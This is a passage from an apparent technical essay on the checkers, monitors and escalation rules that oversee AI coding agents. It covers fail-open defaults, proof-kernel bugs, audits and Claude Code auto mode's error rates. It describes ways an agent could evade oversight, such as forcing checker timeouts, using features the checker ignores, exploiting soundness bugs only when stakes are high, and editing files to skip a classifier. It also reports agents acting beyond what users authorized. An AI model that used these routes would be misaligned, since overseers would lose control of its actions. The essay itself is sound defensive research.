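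A proof might not have prevented the escape either. The tests had treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but agents could also make it send requests to other servers. A valid proof based on the same assumption would not have covered that route.

### Failing open and failing closed

Suppose first that the static checker works alone and a fixed rule handles its 3,070 abstentions.

| Rule | Harmful actions that pass | Harmless actions blocked |
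|---|---|---|
| Fail open on everything | 100 | 0 |
| Fail open on timeouts, closed on "cannot decide" | 40 | 2,710 |
| Fail closed on timeouts, open on "cannot decide" | 60 | 260 |
| Fail closed on everything | 0 | 2,970 |

Failing open on everything lets all 100 harmful actions through, exactly as if there were no checker.

The better default depends on the share of harmful items and the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose missing a harmful action costs M and blocking a harmless one costs B. If we compare expected costs, as Chow's rule does, failing open is cheaper only when the harmful share is below B / (M + B). With the earlier figures of M = $1,000 and B = $20, that threshold is about 2%.

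The timeouts are far above the break-even point. Failing open on them costs 40 × $1,000 = $40,000, while failing closed costs 260 × $20 = $5,200. For the "cannot decide" results, the costs are close, at $60,000 for failing open and $54,200 for failing closed.

The monitor and the judge reduce the number of "cannot decide" results, but they don't change the figures for timeouts. With both in place, the judge passes 2 harmful actions. Failing open on timeouts would raise that to 42, which could cancel most of the benefit of the three checkers.

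### Linux refuses what it cannot finish checking

Linux has a feature called eBPF that lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. A faulty program there could crash the machine, so a static analyzer called the verifier examines each program first. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, the verifier explores at most 1 million instructions. If it hasn't finished by then, the kernel fails closed by refusing to load the program.

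The limit applies to the total number of instructions the verifier inspects across all paths, not to the length of the program, according to the reference site eBPF Docs. Branches therefore add to the total. Twenty yes-or-no tests in a row can create 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 paths in a program of fewer than 100 instructions. The verifier can skip a path that leads to a situation it has already covered, but it doesn't detect every such case. It also follows simple loops one iteration at a time. According to *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution*, a 2026 article from the Linux news site LWN, this can push a program over the limit even though a better implementation would have accepted it.

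The limit used to be 128,000. Starovoitov (2019) raised it in the kernel patch *bpf: increase complexity limit and maximum program size* after making the verifier much faster. A typical computer could then process 1 million instructions in about a tenth of a second.

The main problem for developers is that they can't easily predict whether the verifier will accept a program. The Linux kernel documentation lists further limits, for example on nested calls and on the number of states the verifier stores for each instruction, and concludes that the only way to find out is to try to load the program. *test verifier changes on cilium bpf programs* (2025) describes a test setup used by the networking project Cilium. It records how many instructions the verifier processes for each program under each combination of build and load settings, so developers can see how close each program is to the limit.

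Kernel developers promise that new versions will accept every program that earlier versions accepted. This protects users, but it makes the limit hard to lower. A team that runs an oversight pipeline should be cautious about making such a promise, because it may need to lower a limit after an attack.

The explanation that comes with a refusal also matters, because a developer who reads "BPF program is too large" may try to shorten a program that is already short. In May 2026, the proposed patch series *bpf: better error reporting when verifier hits 1M instructions limit* aimed to report which chains of function calls had used up the instruction budget. In August 2026, according to the Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.c*, Linux adopted redesigned error reports that point to the relevant source code and list the events that led to the failure. Coding agents need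 this information as much as human developers do, because an agent that learns only that its script timed out has to guess what to change.

### AI guardrails often let the item through

Microsoft made the opposite choice for the content filter in its Azure OpenAI service. The filter runs prompts and answers through classifiers for hate, violence and other harmful content. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* states that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering". The response has the same success code and stated reason for ending as a normal answer. The only sign of a problem is an error object in the filter results, with the message "The contents are not filtered".

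Microsoft advises developers to check for that object. An application that checks can fail closed by withholding the answer, but without the check it will show unfiltered text and no one will notice.

OpenAI's open-source Guardrails library also fails open by default. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a guardrail fails to execute, for instance because of an invalid model name in its settings, the library returns `tripwire_triggered=False`. A guardrail returns the same value when it has examined the content and found nothing wrong, so a typo could disable a check for months. OpenAI calls this default "Fail-Safe Mode", which is misleading for oversight because the mode protects the application's ability to keep running. An optional "Fail-Secure Mode" raises an exception instead.

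A similar library from the software company Mend also continues by default, but it records crashes more clearly. According to Mend's *Error handling*, a crashed guardrail returns `execution_failed=True` and `enforcement_triggered=False`, so an application can tell a crash from a clean result and respond differently.

Failing open can be reasonable for a chatbot because nearly all requests are harmless, one bad answer usually does limited damage, and a filter outage would otherwise stop every application that relies on the filter. That reasoning is much weaker for an agent that can delete files, so a team building an agent with one of these services should look up the default before launch, then test it by deliberately making the filter fail.

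Failing closed causes far less disruption when a checker's coverage is high. Amazon's Zelkova service uses solvers to determine whether a customer's access policy would make data public. D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*, tested it on 700,000 policies with a limit of 3 seconds per check, and it finished in time for all but about seven (99.999%). Failing closed would mean treating those seven as public, which would inconvenience at most seven customers. In the running example, failing closed blocks 2,970 harmless actions out of 10,000.

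### Timeouts that the agent can cause

The 13.3% figure for timeouts describes one batch and could change quickly, because whoever writes a script influences how long it takes to check. Starovoitov mentions that before the 2019 speed improvements, crafted programs could take the eBPF verifier several seconds to check. An agent could similarly put twenty irrelevant tests before `rm -rf`. The script would delete the same files, but a checker that follows every path separately would time out. A checker that merges paths would handle this script in time, though other scripts may slow it down.

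If timeouts fail open, an agent can get around the checker by slowing it down. In the running example, an agent that could make the checker time out on every harmful script would get all 100 harmful actions through instead of 40. It wouldn't need to plan this, because an agent that keeps rewriting a script until something runs may discover that long, tangled scripts succeed. Slowing the checker doesn't help the agent if timeouts fail closed.

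If a checker fails closed, someone could hold up everyone else's work by submitting slow items. A separate time allowance for each agent or user limits that damage. Overloading a shared filter that fails open does more harm, because it switches the filter off for every user.

### A limit on filters weaker than the model

A faster or better-trained filter would reduce these problems, but only up to a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves such a limit for filters that screen a language model's prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

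The proof assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals while it is in use, and that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic puzzles that are quick to create but can't be solved without a set amount of computing. Cryptographers have proposed such puzzles, but their security rests on unproven assumptions.

A companion result covers outputs. For every model, there is another model of similar speed whose outputs are harmful by some standard, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's outputs. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model.

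The paper concludes that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but these theorems don't establish that. They show that some models defeat every such filter, not that a particular commercial model does. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways, but reply that vulnerabilities in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. This is a good reason not to call a fast filter a guarantee, but it doesn't show that fast filters are useless.

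The prompt theorem also requires the filter to accept harmless prompts with high probability. If the filter is allowed to abstain and the pipeline fails closed, it can avoid passing harmful prompts by blocking everything it can't certify. But it can't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it must block the harmless ones too. For a checker that is sound in passing, the theorem therefore limits coverage.

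Ball and colleagues assume the filter is weaker than the model because an equally powerful filter could replace the model, and somebody would then have to align the filter. But a pipeline doesn't need to give every item the same amount of time. It could check most actions quickly and use far more compute on a few hundred difficult ones than the agent used to write them.

### Rerunning with a larger budget

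In the running example, suppose that ten times the budget lets the static checker certify 200 more of the 260 harmless timeouts:

| Timeouts | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget: 300 | 260 | 40 | 13.3% |
| Ten times the budget: 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |

All 40 harmful actions still time out, because this checker never certifies a harmful one. Failing closed on timeouts now blocks 60 harmless actions instead of 260. Failing open would still let the 40 harmful actions through, so the extra computing would not have improved safety.

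Most of the extra computing time goes to actions that never get a verdict. If the original limit was 10 seconds, each of the 100 remaining actions now takes 100 seconds, or about 2.8 hours of computing in total, and some of the agents would have to wait. A rerun is worth trying only on items that reached a limit, as the Z3 bug illustrates, and it needs a final limit.

### Making the producer do the work

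As with Lean, a checker can require a proof instead of searching longer. Hao Sun proposed this for eBPF in November 2025, in the patch series *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. One program in the discussion checked that a number was at most 499. It later kept only the number's last nine binary digits, which cannot make it larger, and used the result as a position in a table of 501 bytes. This was safe, but the verifier no longer had the limit from the earlier check. It calculated that the position could be as high as 511 and rejected the program.

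Under Sun's design, when the verifier reaches such a point, it works out a condition that would make it safe to continue and sends that condition out of the kernel. A large, untrusted solver searches for a proof, and a much smaller program inside the kernel, about 5,000 lines long, checks it. Checking time grows in proportion to the length of the proof, and even the largest proofs, at around 8 megabytes, took less than about 3 seconds. The kernel can therefore estimate how long a check will take from the size of the proof before starting it.

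This change let the verifier accept 403 of 512 programs that it had previously refused (79%). Starovoitov, who helps maintain eBPF, asked how varied these programs were. Sun explained that the 512 were left after removing near-duplicates from 1,588 files, and that some still came from the same source code compiled with different settings. The share could be lower for a more varied collection.

Most of Sun's examples are programs that the verifier rejected because its ranges were too loose, not because it ran out of budget. Loops often do use up the budget. As future work, Sun suggests that the submitter also supply the set of states a loop can reach, so that the kernel would only have to confirm that set in one pass. The Linux Plumbers Conference (2026) included newer work on a restricted language for such certificates, designed around the facts that matter for eBPF programs.

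Kang and Kim recommend designing new systems from the start so that their safety can be proved. An agent could likewise write its script and the proof together, choosing simple steps that are easy to prove safe.

### Restricting what the agent can write

A designer can also restrict the language so that hard cases rarely arise. Amazon's policy language can express only limited kinds of rule, but deciding whether a policy is safe is still PSPACE-complete in general, so known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. According to *Block Public Access* (2020), Amazon's system first removes the parts of a policy that grant access only to trusted parties. The system can then usually decide whether the policy is safe from the form of what remains, without using the solver.

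D'Antoni and colleagues made one of the harder questions manageable by rephrasing it. Their service treats a policy as public if it allows access from more than 16,777,216 internet addresses, but counting addresses is difficult for the solvers it uses. The researchers therefore group addresses that the policy must treat alike, test one from each group and add up the sizes of the groups that have access. In their example, two of the three groups have access, with 33,554,432 and 16,777,216 addresses, so the policy is public.

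For an agent, the equivalent would be to replace the shell with a few fixed operations, such as "delete these named files in the project folder". The checker could then look up each file in a known amount of time, so a timeout would mean that something was broken. Kang and Kim's proposition would no longer apply, because a complete check would have a known limit. Ball and colleagues' theorem on prompts would not apply either if the operations allowed so few forms of input that the harmless ones no longer varied enough for it. But some useful tasks would not fit these operations. An agent that needs to run `python cleanup.py` would have to ask for an exception, and that request would need its own rule.

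## Testing whether the checker is as sound as claimed

In the running example, we have so far assumed that none of the 6,930 actions the static checker certifies are harmful. A real operator would be relying on a claim by the checker's developers, who may have tested it only on the cases they thought of.

### Four things that have to be right

Suppose a checker certifies that a script deletes nothing outside the project folder. This result is reliable only if the specification expresses what its authors meant, the checker's model of the world is accurate, the translation of the script into the checker's language is faithful, and the checker's own code is correct. Each of these conditions has failed in real systems.

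Even heavily verified software can have a faulty specification. The developers of libcrux, a cryptographic library, proved parts of it correct and wrote in February 2026 that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software (2026), which was in an open dispute with them, replied that it had found three. Two were in the mathematical specification of ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers.

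A proof about a program usually assumes that the software underneath it is correct, and that assumption can be wrong. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes running a fuzzer on a verified version of the compression library zlib. The fuzzer found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The package registry was a similar gap in the tests of OpenAI's sandbox.

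Translation errors are common in mathematics benchmarks. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of problems translated into Lean, with about 10,000 problems across all their variants. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and this changed the meaning of several translated problems. Another problem had assumptions that could never all be true, so its theorem had a trivial proof. Automatic checks certified 398 such defects, although some are duplicates because the variants overlap.

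In July 2026, Lean's kernel, the program that checks its proofs, accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel did not check one part of certain definitions. The error was in the kernel's code, not in the theory it implements.

### Analyses that skip part of the language

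Benjamin Livshits and colleagues (*In Defense of Soundiness*, 2015) wrote that every realistic whole-program analysis they knew of made some unsound choices on purpose. They called an analysis "soundy" if it covers most of a programming language soundly but ignores a few specific features.

Reflection in Java is a typical example. It lets a program compute the name of a method as text and then run that method. A sound analysis that can't determine the text has to assume that almost any method might run, which makes its results too vague to be useful. Most analyses therefore ignore some uses of reflection, and their guarantee covers only programs without those uses. Livshits and colleagues asked developers to state which features each analysis ignores, not to stop ignoring them.

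That is a sensible compromise for finding bugs in ordinary software, but it is risky when an agent writes its own scripts, because the agent can use a feature the checker ignores as easily as any other. An operator can restore the guarantee by having the checker abstain whenever a script might use such a feature. If this applied to 500 of the 6,930 certified scripts in the running example, coverage would fall from 69.3% to 64.3%. Coverage can fall much further, as with Smaragdakis's defensive analysis of Java.

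### Rounding in verified neural networks

A verified neural network can behave differently once deployed, because computers round numbers. Standard 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. Adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because rounding removes the 1, while subtracting first gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums into pieces, and the order they add them in can depend on the hardware and the number of inputs. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines.

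*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), by Attila Szász, Balázs Bánhelyi and Márk Jelasity, distinguishes theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output that exact arithmetic would give, and practically sound if they contain the output that the deployed machine gives. The researchers built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly, which fooled every verifier they tested.

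An ordinary network contains no such switch, and rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the differences between its scores. The attack therefore matters most to an operator who verifies a network from an untrusted supplier. That operator would have to verify the exact arithmetic of the deployed system, which the researchers argue is computationally much harder. Fixing the order and precision of the arithmetic in deployment would at least leave fewer cases to check.

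### Proofs that the kernel never checked

A correct kernel doesn't help if the software around it misreports what the kernel checked. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a command that searches for proofs could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the normal kernel check. The proof still contained an unproved placeholder, but a bug suppressed the usual warning. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that this affected at least three supposed proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, including one for a problem from the miniF2F benchmark and two for PutnamBench.

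In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) looked for more cases by having a small version of the same model attempt PutnamBench problems, then listing the axioms behind every proof that compiled. An unproved placeholder appears in that list even if a text search for it finds nothing. At 128 attempts per problem, the audit removed 8 apparent successes from ordinary sampling and 19 from a tree search. Their test environment used Lean 4.15.0, so the bug was still producing false passes for people who had not upgraded.

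The Lean community later released comparator, a stricter evaluator. It accepts only proofs that rest on an approved set of axioms, and it forbids shortcuts that make a result depend on Lean's whole compiler instead of just the kernel. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, a developer says that comparator is designed to guard against some attacks nobody has yet tried, and that kernels written by other people are easy to add. Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that comparator doesn't solve every problem of this kind, so they also recommend using a patched version of Lean and checking the list of axioms.

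### Lean's kernel bugs in 2026

Comparator still relies on a kernel, and in the summer of 2026 people using AI found several bugs in Lean's kernel. According to the release notes for Lean 4.32.1, dated 22 July, Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol found one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement from which anything follows. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator users.

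The Collatz bug was more serious because it worked even against comparator, according to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published the false disproof, which he had produced with AI assistance. Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug on 28 July. De Moura recounts that the developers pushed a fix one hour later and released the patched version the same day. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists all earlier versions of Lean 4 as affected.

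Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, fixed another bug that affected comparator users, according to the release notes. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more, which he had found with the company's internal models. Lean fixed them in version 4.33.1, released on 21 August, and the release notes for version 4.34.0 describe the fixes in detail. The table lists the Collatz bug and the three Selsam reported alongside the results from nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different programming language.

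| What went wrong in Lean | First fixed in | Did nanoda accept the bad proof? |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel skipped a check on certain definitions (the Collatz bug) | 4.32.2 | A week-old version did, because of an unrelated bug |
| Stored results made the answer to a question depend on earlier questions | 4.33.1 | No |
| The kernel answered "no" to a question it could not settle | 4.33.1 | Yes |
| A counter used in managing memory overflowed | 4.33.1 | No, because nanoda does not use Lean's runtime |

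Two of these bugs came from the kernel mishandling its own incomplete checks. To check a proof, the kernel often has to determine whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test for this is sound but incomplete, so it can confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, yet fail to confirm that A equals C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, so after confirming the first two equations it would also confirm the third. That answer was not necessarily wrong, but the kernel now gave different answers to the same question at different times, and a crafted proof could exploit the inconsistency. The fix makes the answer depend only on the two expressions being compared.

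The other bug resembles a pipeline that fails open. The kernel has to determine whether an expression is a proposition, because propositions need an extra safeguard. When it couldn't determine this, it treated the expression as a non-proposition and skipped the safeguard. It now rejects such expressions. Designers who have chosen how the pipeline handles abstentions should therefore also look for abstentions inside each checker.

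According to Lean's release notes, OpenAI's three bugs require deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources but not for people checking their own ordinary work. In an oversight pipeline, the system under suspicion writes the proof, and a capable agent could search for such bugs itself.

The trusted base also includes code outside the kernel. Lean 4.33.1 replaced an old copy of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, whose bugs could cause incorrect results. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical proof of the theorem as checked. Trail of Bits found the cause, a flaw in a function that extracts pieces of text, while trying out a new code review method with GPT-5.6.

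### Planting violations and comparing checkers

An operator can test a checker by giving it items known to violate the specification. For the static checker, the operator could take certified scripts and change each one so that it deletes something outside the project folder. Each changed script is then known to violate the specification, so any pass disproves the soundness claim. The set should include violations aimed at each of the four parts, such as links that lead out of the folder and language features that the analysis may ignore. The scripts should be checked but never run on a real machine.

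Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench, tests whether proof checkers accept invalid proofs. In November 2026, it ran 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accepted at least one, and the worst accepted six. The test bench ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, and counts crashes and timeouts as declining to answer. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes one checker as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", yet the same version accepted two invalid proofs. Another entry, *Checker "always-decline"*, declines every test and so never gives a wrong answer.

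The official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but this is weaker evidence of soundness than it looks because the tests cover flaws that people have already thought of, including some of those from the summer. *Lean4Lean (2024)*, which presents a Lean kernel written in Lean, explains that soundness bugs are rare and usually occur where "the developer did not even consider the error condition". A tester who thinks like the developer will probably omit the same cases.

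Independent checkers help test soundness because different developers tend to overlook different things. The operator runs two or more on the same item, accepts it only if all of them pass, and has someone investigate every disagreement. For Lean proofs, the extra checking now takes little time. The official kernel takes 33.7 minutes of computing time to check Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics, while the fastest independent checker takes 63 seconds.

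Two checkers written by different people can still share a bug. The kernel from *Lean4Lean* had the Collatz bug too, because its developer had ported that part from the official kernel. An adversary can also get an invalid proof past checkers whose bugs are unrelated. Kumar's disproof passed both the official kernel and an old version of nanoda because it was built to exploit a different bug in each. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. An operator therefore needs to keep every checker up to date, including backups.

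### Searching for wrong passes automatically

Planted violations come from a fixed list, but an automated search can generate new ones for as long as the operator funds it. The search needs a way to recognize a wrong pass without asking a person each time. This is easy with proof checkers, because any accepted proof of False means the checker has a bug. For example, after the equality bug in Lean was reported, an OpenAI agent produced two distinct exploits for it. Max notes in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its bugs deliberately.

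To test the static checker, the operator can run each script it certifies in a disposable copy of the file system with many different inputs. If a script ever deletes a file outside the project folder, the checker was wrong to certify it, and the run shows how the deletion happened. A language model can suggest scripts and inputs that are likely to expose such errors. This model should be at least as capable as the agent under oversight, since otherwise the agent may find bugs that the search misses.

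A search that finds no wrong passes doesn't prove that the checker is sound, because a limited search can miss some. The operator should record how much searching was done and repeat the search after every change to the checker, the agent's tools or the operating system. They should also add each violation that the checker wrongly passed to the planted violations, so that the tests will catch the bug if a later version reintroduces it.

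### What a random audit can show

A random audit can estimate how many of the items a checker passes in normal use are harmful, which planted violations can't do. An auditor draws passed items at random and examines each one closely. If none of n items violates the specification, the exact binomial upper bound on the violation rate among passed items, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

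| Audited passes, no violation found | Harmful share is below | Harmful actions possible per 6,930 passes | Work at 5 minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 69 | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 7 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Fewer than 1 | 2,500 hours |

Auditing 3,000 passes takes one person about six weeks of full-time work. Even if the audit finds no violations, the rate of harmful passes could be as high as 0.1%, or about seven per batch. Added to the 100 known harmful actions, these would mean the checker misses 6.5% of all harmful actions. The 0.1% bound also assumes that the auditor notices every violation. If the auditor notices only 80% of them, the bound rises to 0.125%.

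Smaller audits often miss real problems. In the running example, the judge passed 1,786 actions, of which 2 were harmful. An auditor who examined 300 passes at random would miss both harmful ones about 69% of the time. To improve the odds, the auditor can sample risky-looking passes more heavily, such as scripts that call other programs or that almost reached the time limit, but must then correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the overall rate of harmful passes.

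Random audits are weakest against an agent that knows of a violation the checker wrongly passes and uses it only when the stakes are high. If the agent uses it once in 100,000 passes, a random audit of 3,000 of those passes has about a 3% chance of including it. Planted violations and automated search work better here because they don't depend on the violation appearing in normal use.

If an audit finds a wrong pass, the checker is not sound, however low the estimated rate. The developers then need to work out which of the four parts failed, because blocking only that script would leave the cause in place.

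### Does a proof only move trust elsewhere?

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that machine-checked proofs still require trust but hide it in software. Anyone who accepts such a proof has to trust the definitions, the translation, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel, and the operating system. They add that one false statement in a widely used library would let people prove anything that builds on it. Kang and Kim partly agree, arguing that a proof of safety moves the remaining risk elsewhere.

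Events in 2026 support much of this. Most of the failures described here happened outside the kernel, and the kernel itself had several bugs. But DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they blame nanoda's failure on blind spots it shared with Lean. In the Collatz case, the two bugs were unrelated, and nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported Lean's. The question that the kernel could not settle is a better example for their argument, because a shared failure did occur there.

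Their other main objection is that a proof nobody can read gives mathematicians no understanding. This matters much less for oversight. An operator who wants to know whether a script will delete the wrong files doesn't need to understand the proof, although someone does need to read and understand the specification.

Trusting a proof kernel is also different from trusting a learned judge, because a kernel's errors are easier to confirm and repair. A kernel is a small, fixed program that anyone can attack, and a successful attack produces a proof of False that anyone can check. Developers can then find and fix the faulty lines, as Lean's did within an hour. Testers can show that a learned judge got a particular case wrong, but often only by appealing to human labels that may be disputed, and retraining the judge on that case gives no assurance about similar ones. Lawrence Paulson, who created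 the proof assistant Isabelle, points out in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. People still rely on these systems, with good reason, because each repair removes a known way to fool them.

The verdict of a small checker that many people attack and repair is much better evidence than a judge's opinion, but only about the property it checks. The checker can't determine whether "deletes nothing outside the project folder" is what the user needed, while a judge or a person may notice that it isn't. A quick repair also helps less in oversight than in mathematics. After fixing a kernel bug, mathematicians can recheck their stored proofs and withdraw any that fail. An operator can also recheck old proofs to learn which actions should never have passed, but may be unable to recover the files those actions deleted.

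## Writing the escalation rule

After the static checker, the monitor and the judge, 734 of the 10,000 actions still have no verdict, and 50 of them are harmful. Blocking them all would also stop 684 harmless actions, so most operators will want to send at least some to a stronger model or a person. An escalation rule specifies which actions to send, who decides on them, what information goes with them, and what happens if nobody answers.

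### What can trigger an escalation

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | The judge's confidence is below its threshold | Nobody reviews harmful actions that the judge passed confidently |
| Flag | A fast filter marks a command as suspicious | Nobody reviews harmful actions that the filter didn't flag |
| Disagreement | Two judges give different verdicts on a script | Both judges have to examine every action, and they may share a mistake |
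| Repeated denials | The pipeline has blocked three proposals in a row | A harmful action may pass before the third denial |
| Type of action | The agent wants to change a production database | Someone has to list the types in advance |

Engineers who use coding agents every day often decide what to check themselves based on the type of action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who lets a classifier approve all his coding work but personally checks every code review the agent writes to a colleague. A cloud engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to approving each step when the agent works on production systems. Both engineers base the decision on how bad a mistake would be, not on how unsure the classifier is. That makes sense, because an abstention rule never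 sends anyone the classifier's confident mistakes.

### Auto mode, step by step

Claude Code's auto mode is a working escalation rule with published error rates. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, and Anthropic's *permission modes* gives the current rules. Leaving out some special cases, an action goes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules for allowing or denying particular commands. It suspends very broad ones, such as a rule that allows any Python command, because almost anything could then skip the later checks.
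2. It lets the agent read files, and edit files inside the project folder, without further checks. Anthropic's reason is that developers can review edits through version control. Edits to a few protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, still need approval.
3. Other actions, including most shell commands, go to a fast filter. This is a language model that answers yes or no in a single token, under instructions to err on the side of blocking.
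4. If the filter flags the action, the same model examines it again, this time reasoning step by step, and the second answer counts.
5. If the answer is to block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task.
6. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user.

As with the static checker, returning a blocked command to the agent often resolves the block without human review. If the classifier blocks `rm -rf "$DIR"` because the conversation it receives doesn't include a value for `DIR`, the agent can resubmit the command with the full path.

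Splitting the classifier into two stages keeps its compute use low. Only actions that the first stage flags need the second stage's slow reasoning. Both stages receive the same input except for the final instruction, so the second can reuse most of the first's computation.

Filters that screen conversations for misuse have a similar structure. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a light classifier that screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute. Together with probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, this design cut compute 40-fold compared with a single large classifier. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports that combining probes with a language-model classifier gave high accuracy with little compute.

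### Two stages trade misses for false alarms

Anthropic's figures from March 2026 show how the second stage changes the error rates. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees, and misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized.

| Setup | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

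Let m₁ be the fast filter's miss rate, and let m₂ be the share of correctly flagged harmful actions that the reasoning stage then lets through. The miss rate of the two stages together is

m = m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂

With m = 0.17 and m₁ = 0.066, m₂ is 0.111, so the reasoning stage releases about 11% of the harmful actions that the filter caught. It also releases about 95% of the harmless ones, since the share of harmless actions flagged falls from 8.5% to 0.4%.

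The formula also implies that m can't be lower than m₁. Even a perfect second stage would leave the miss rate at 6.6%, because it doesn't receive the actions that the filter passed. The same limit applies to any second stage that receives only flagged items, including a human expert. To get below that limit, the rule must also send the second stage some actions that would otherwise pass, such as those with a medium risk score.

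The value of the second stage depends on the cost of a false alarm. If the classifier examined all 10,000 actions in the running example, the filter alone would pass about 7 harmful actions and block 842 harmless ones. Both stages together would pass 17 and block 40, so the second stage adds about 10 misses and removes about 800 false alarms. If a miss costs $1,000, as before, the second stage is worth using only if a false alarm costs more than about $13.

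A false alarm that makes the agent try another approach probably does far less harm than that. But 842 of them would reach the limit of 20 blocks about 42 times, and a person would have to step in each time. Users also turn off checks that annoy them. OpenAI accepted a modest loss of recall (the share of real problems found) in its automatic code reviewer because, it argued, people bypass a slow or noisy system.

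The 17% is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. It corresponds to 9 misses, which gives an exact 95% interval of 8% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of misses in 52, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. Under the current, stricter rules, "you can force-push" counts as permission only if the user also names the branch.

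### Why another test found 81% misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reported that auto mode missed 81.0% of harmful actions in an independent stress test. The researchers gave 128 maintenance tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an isolated environment with simulated tools. Each task had a fixed list of authorized targets, along with similar ones that the agent had to leave alone. For example, a request to cancel a stale job for ticket 4812 covered `job-dev-4812-a` but not `job-dev-4812-s`.

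The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, of which 142 were harmful:

| Route | Harmful actions | Passed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits in the project folder, which skip the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Actions that the classifier examined | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

Step 2 let the file edits through. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job or deleting stored data, it edited the project file that listed the jobs or data. This matters for projects that keep live settings in their own folder, such as server descriptions that another program then applies. In an ordinary software project, editing a local list wouldn't delete anything from a remote server.

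Even without the file edits, 70.3% is about four times Anthropic's figure, a gap far too large to be chance. The main reason is that the test sets differ. Ji and colleagues built theirs around one hard question, whether the user authorized this exact target. The classifier often can't determine this because it doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools, so it can't look up who owns a job. It also blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it examined, compared with 0.4% on Anthropic's traffic.

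Anthropic's 52 cases may be too easy because they come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing. Ji and colleagues say the two miss rates are not directly comparable, and neither is a safe guide to another team's work. A team whose agents mostly edit code should expect a miss rate closer to 17%, while one whose agents clean up shared servers on vague instructions should plan for a much higher rate. The stress test also used only one model, and a language model labelled the actions, although a human checker agreed with 44 of 50 labels.

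### What people catch

The obvious alternative is to have a person approve each command. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well this works. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and didn't tell them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

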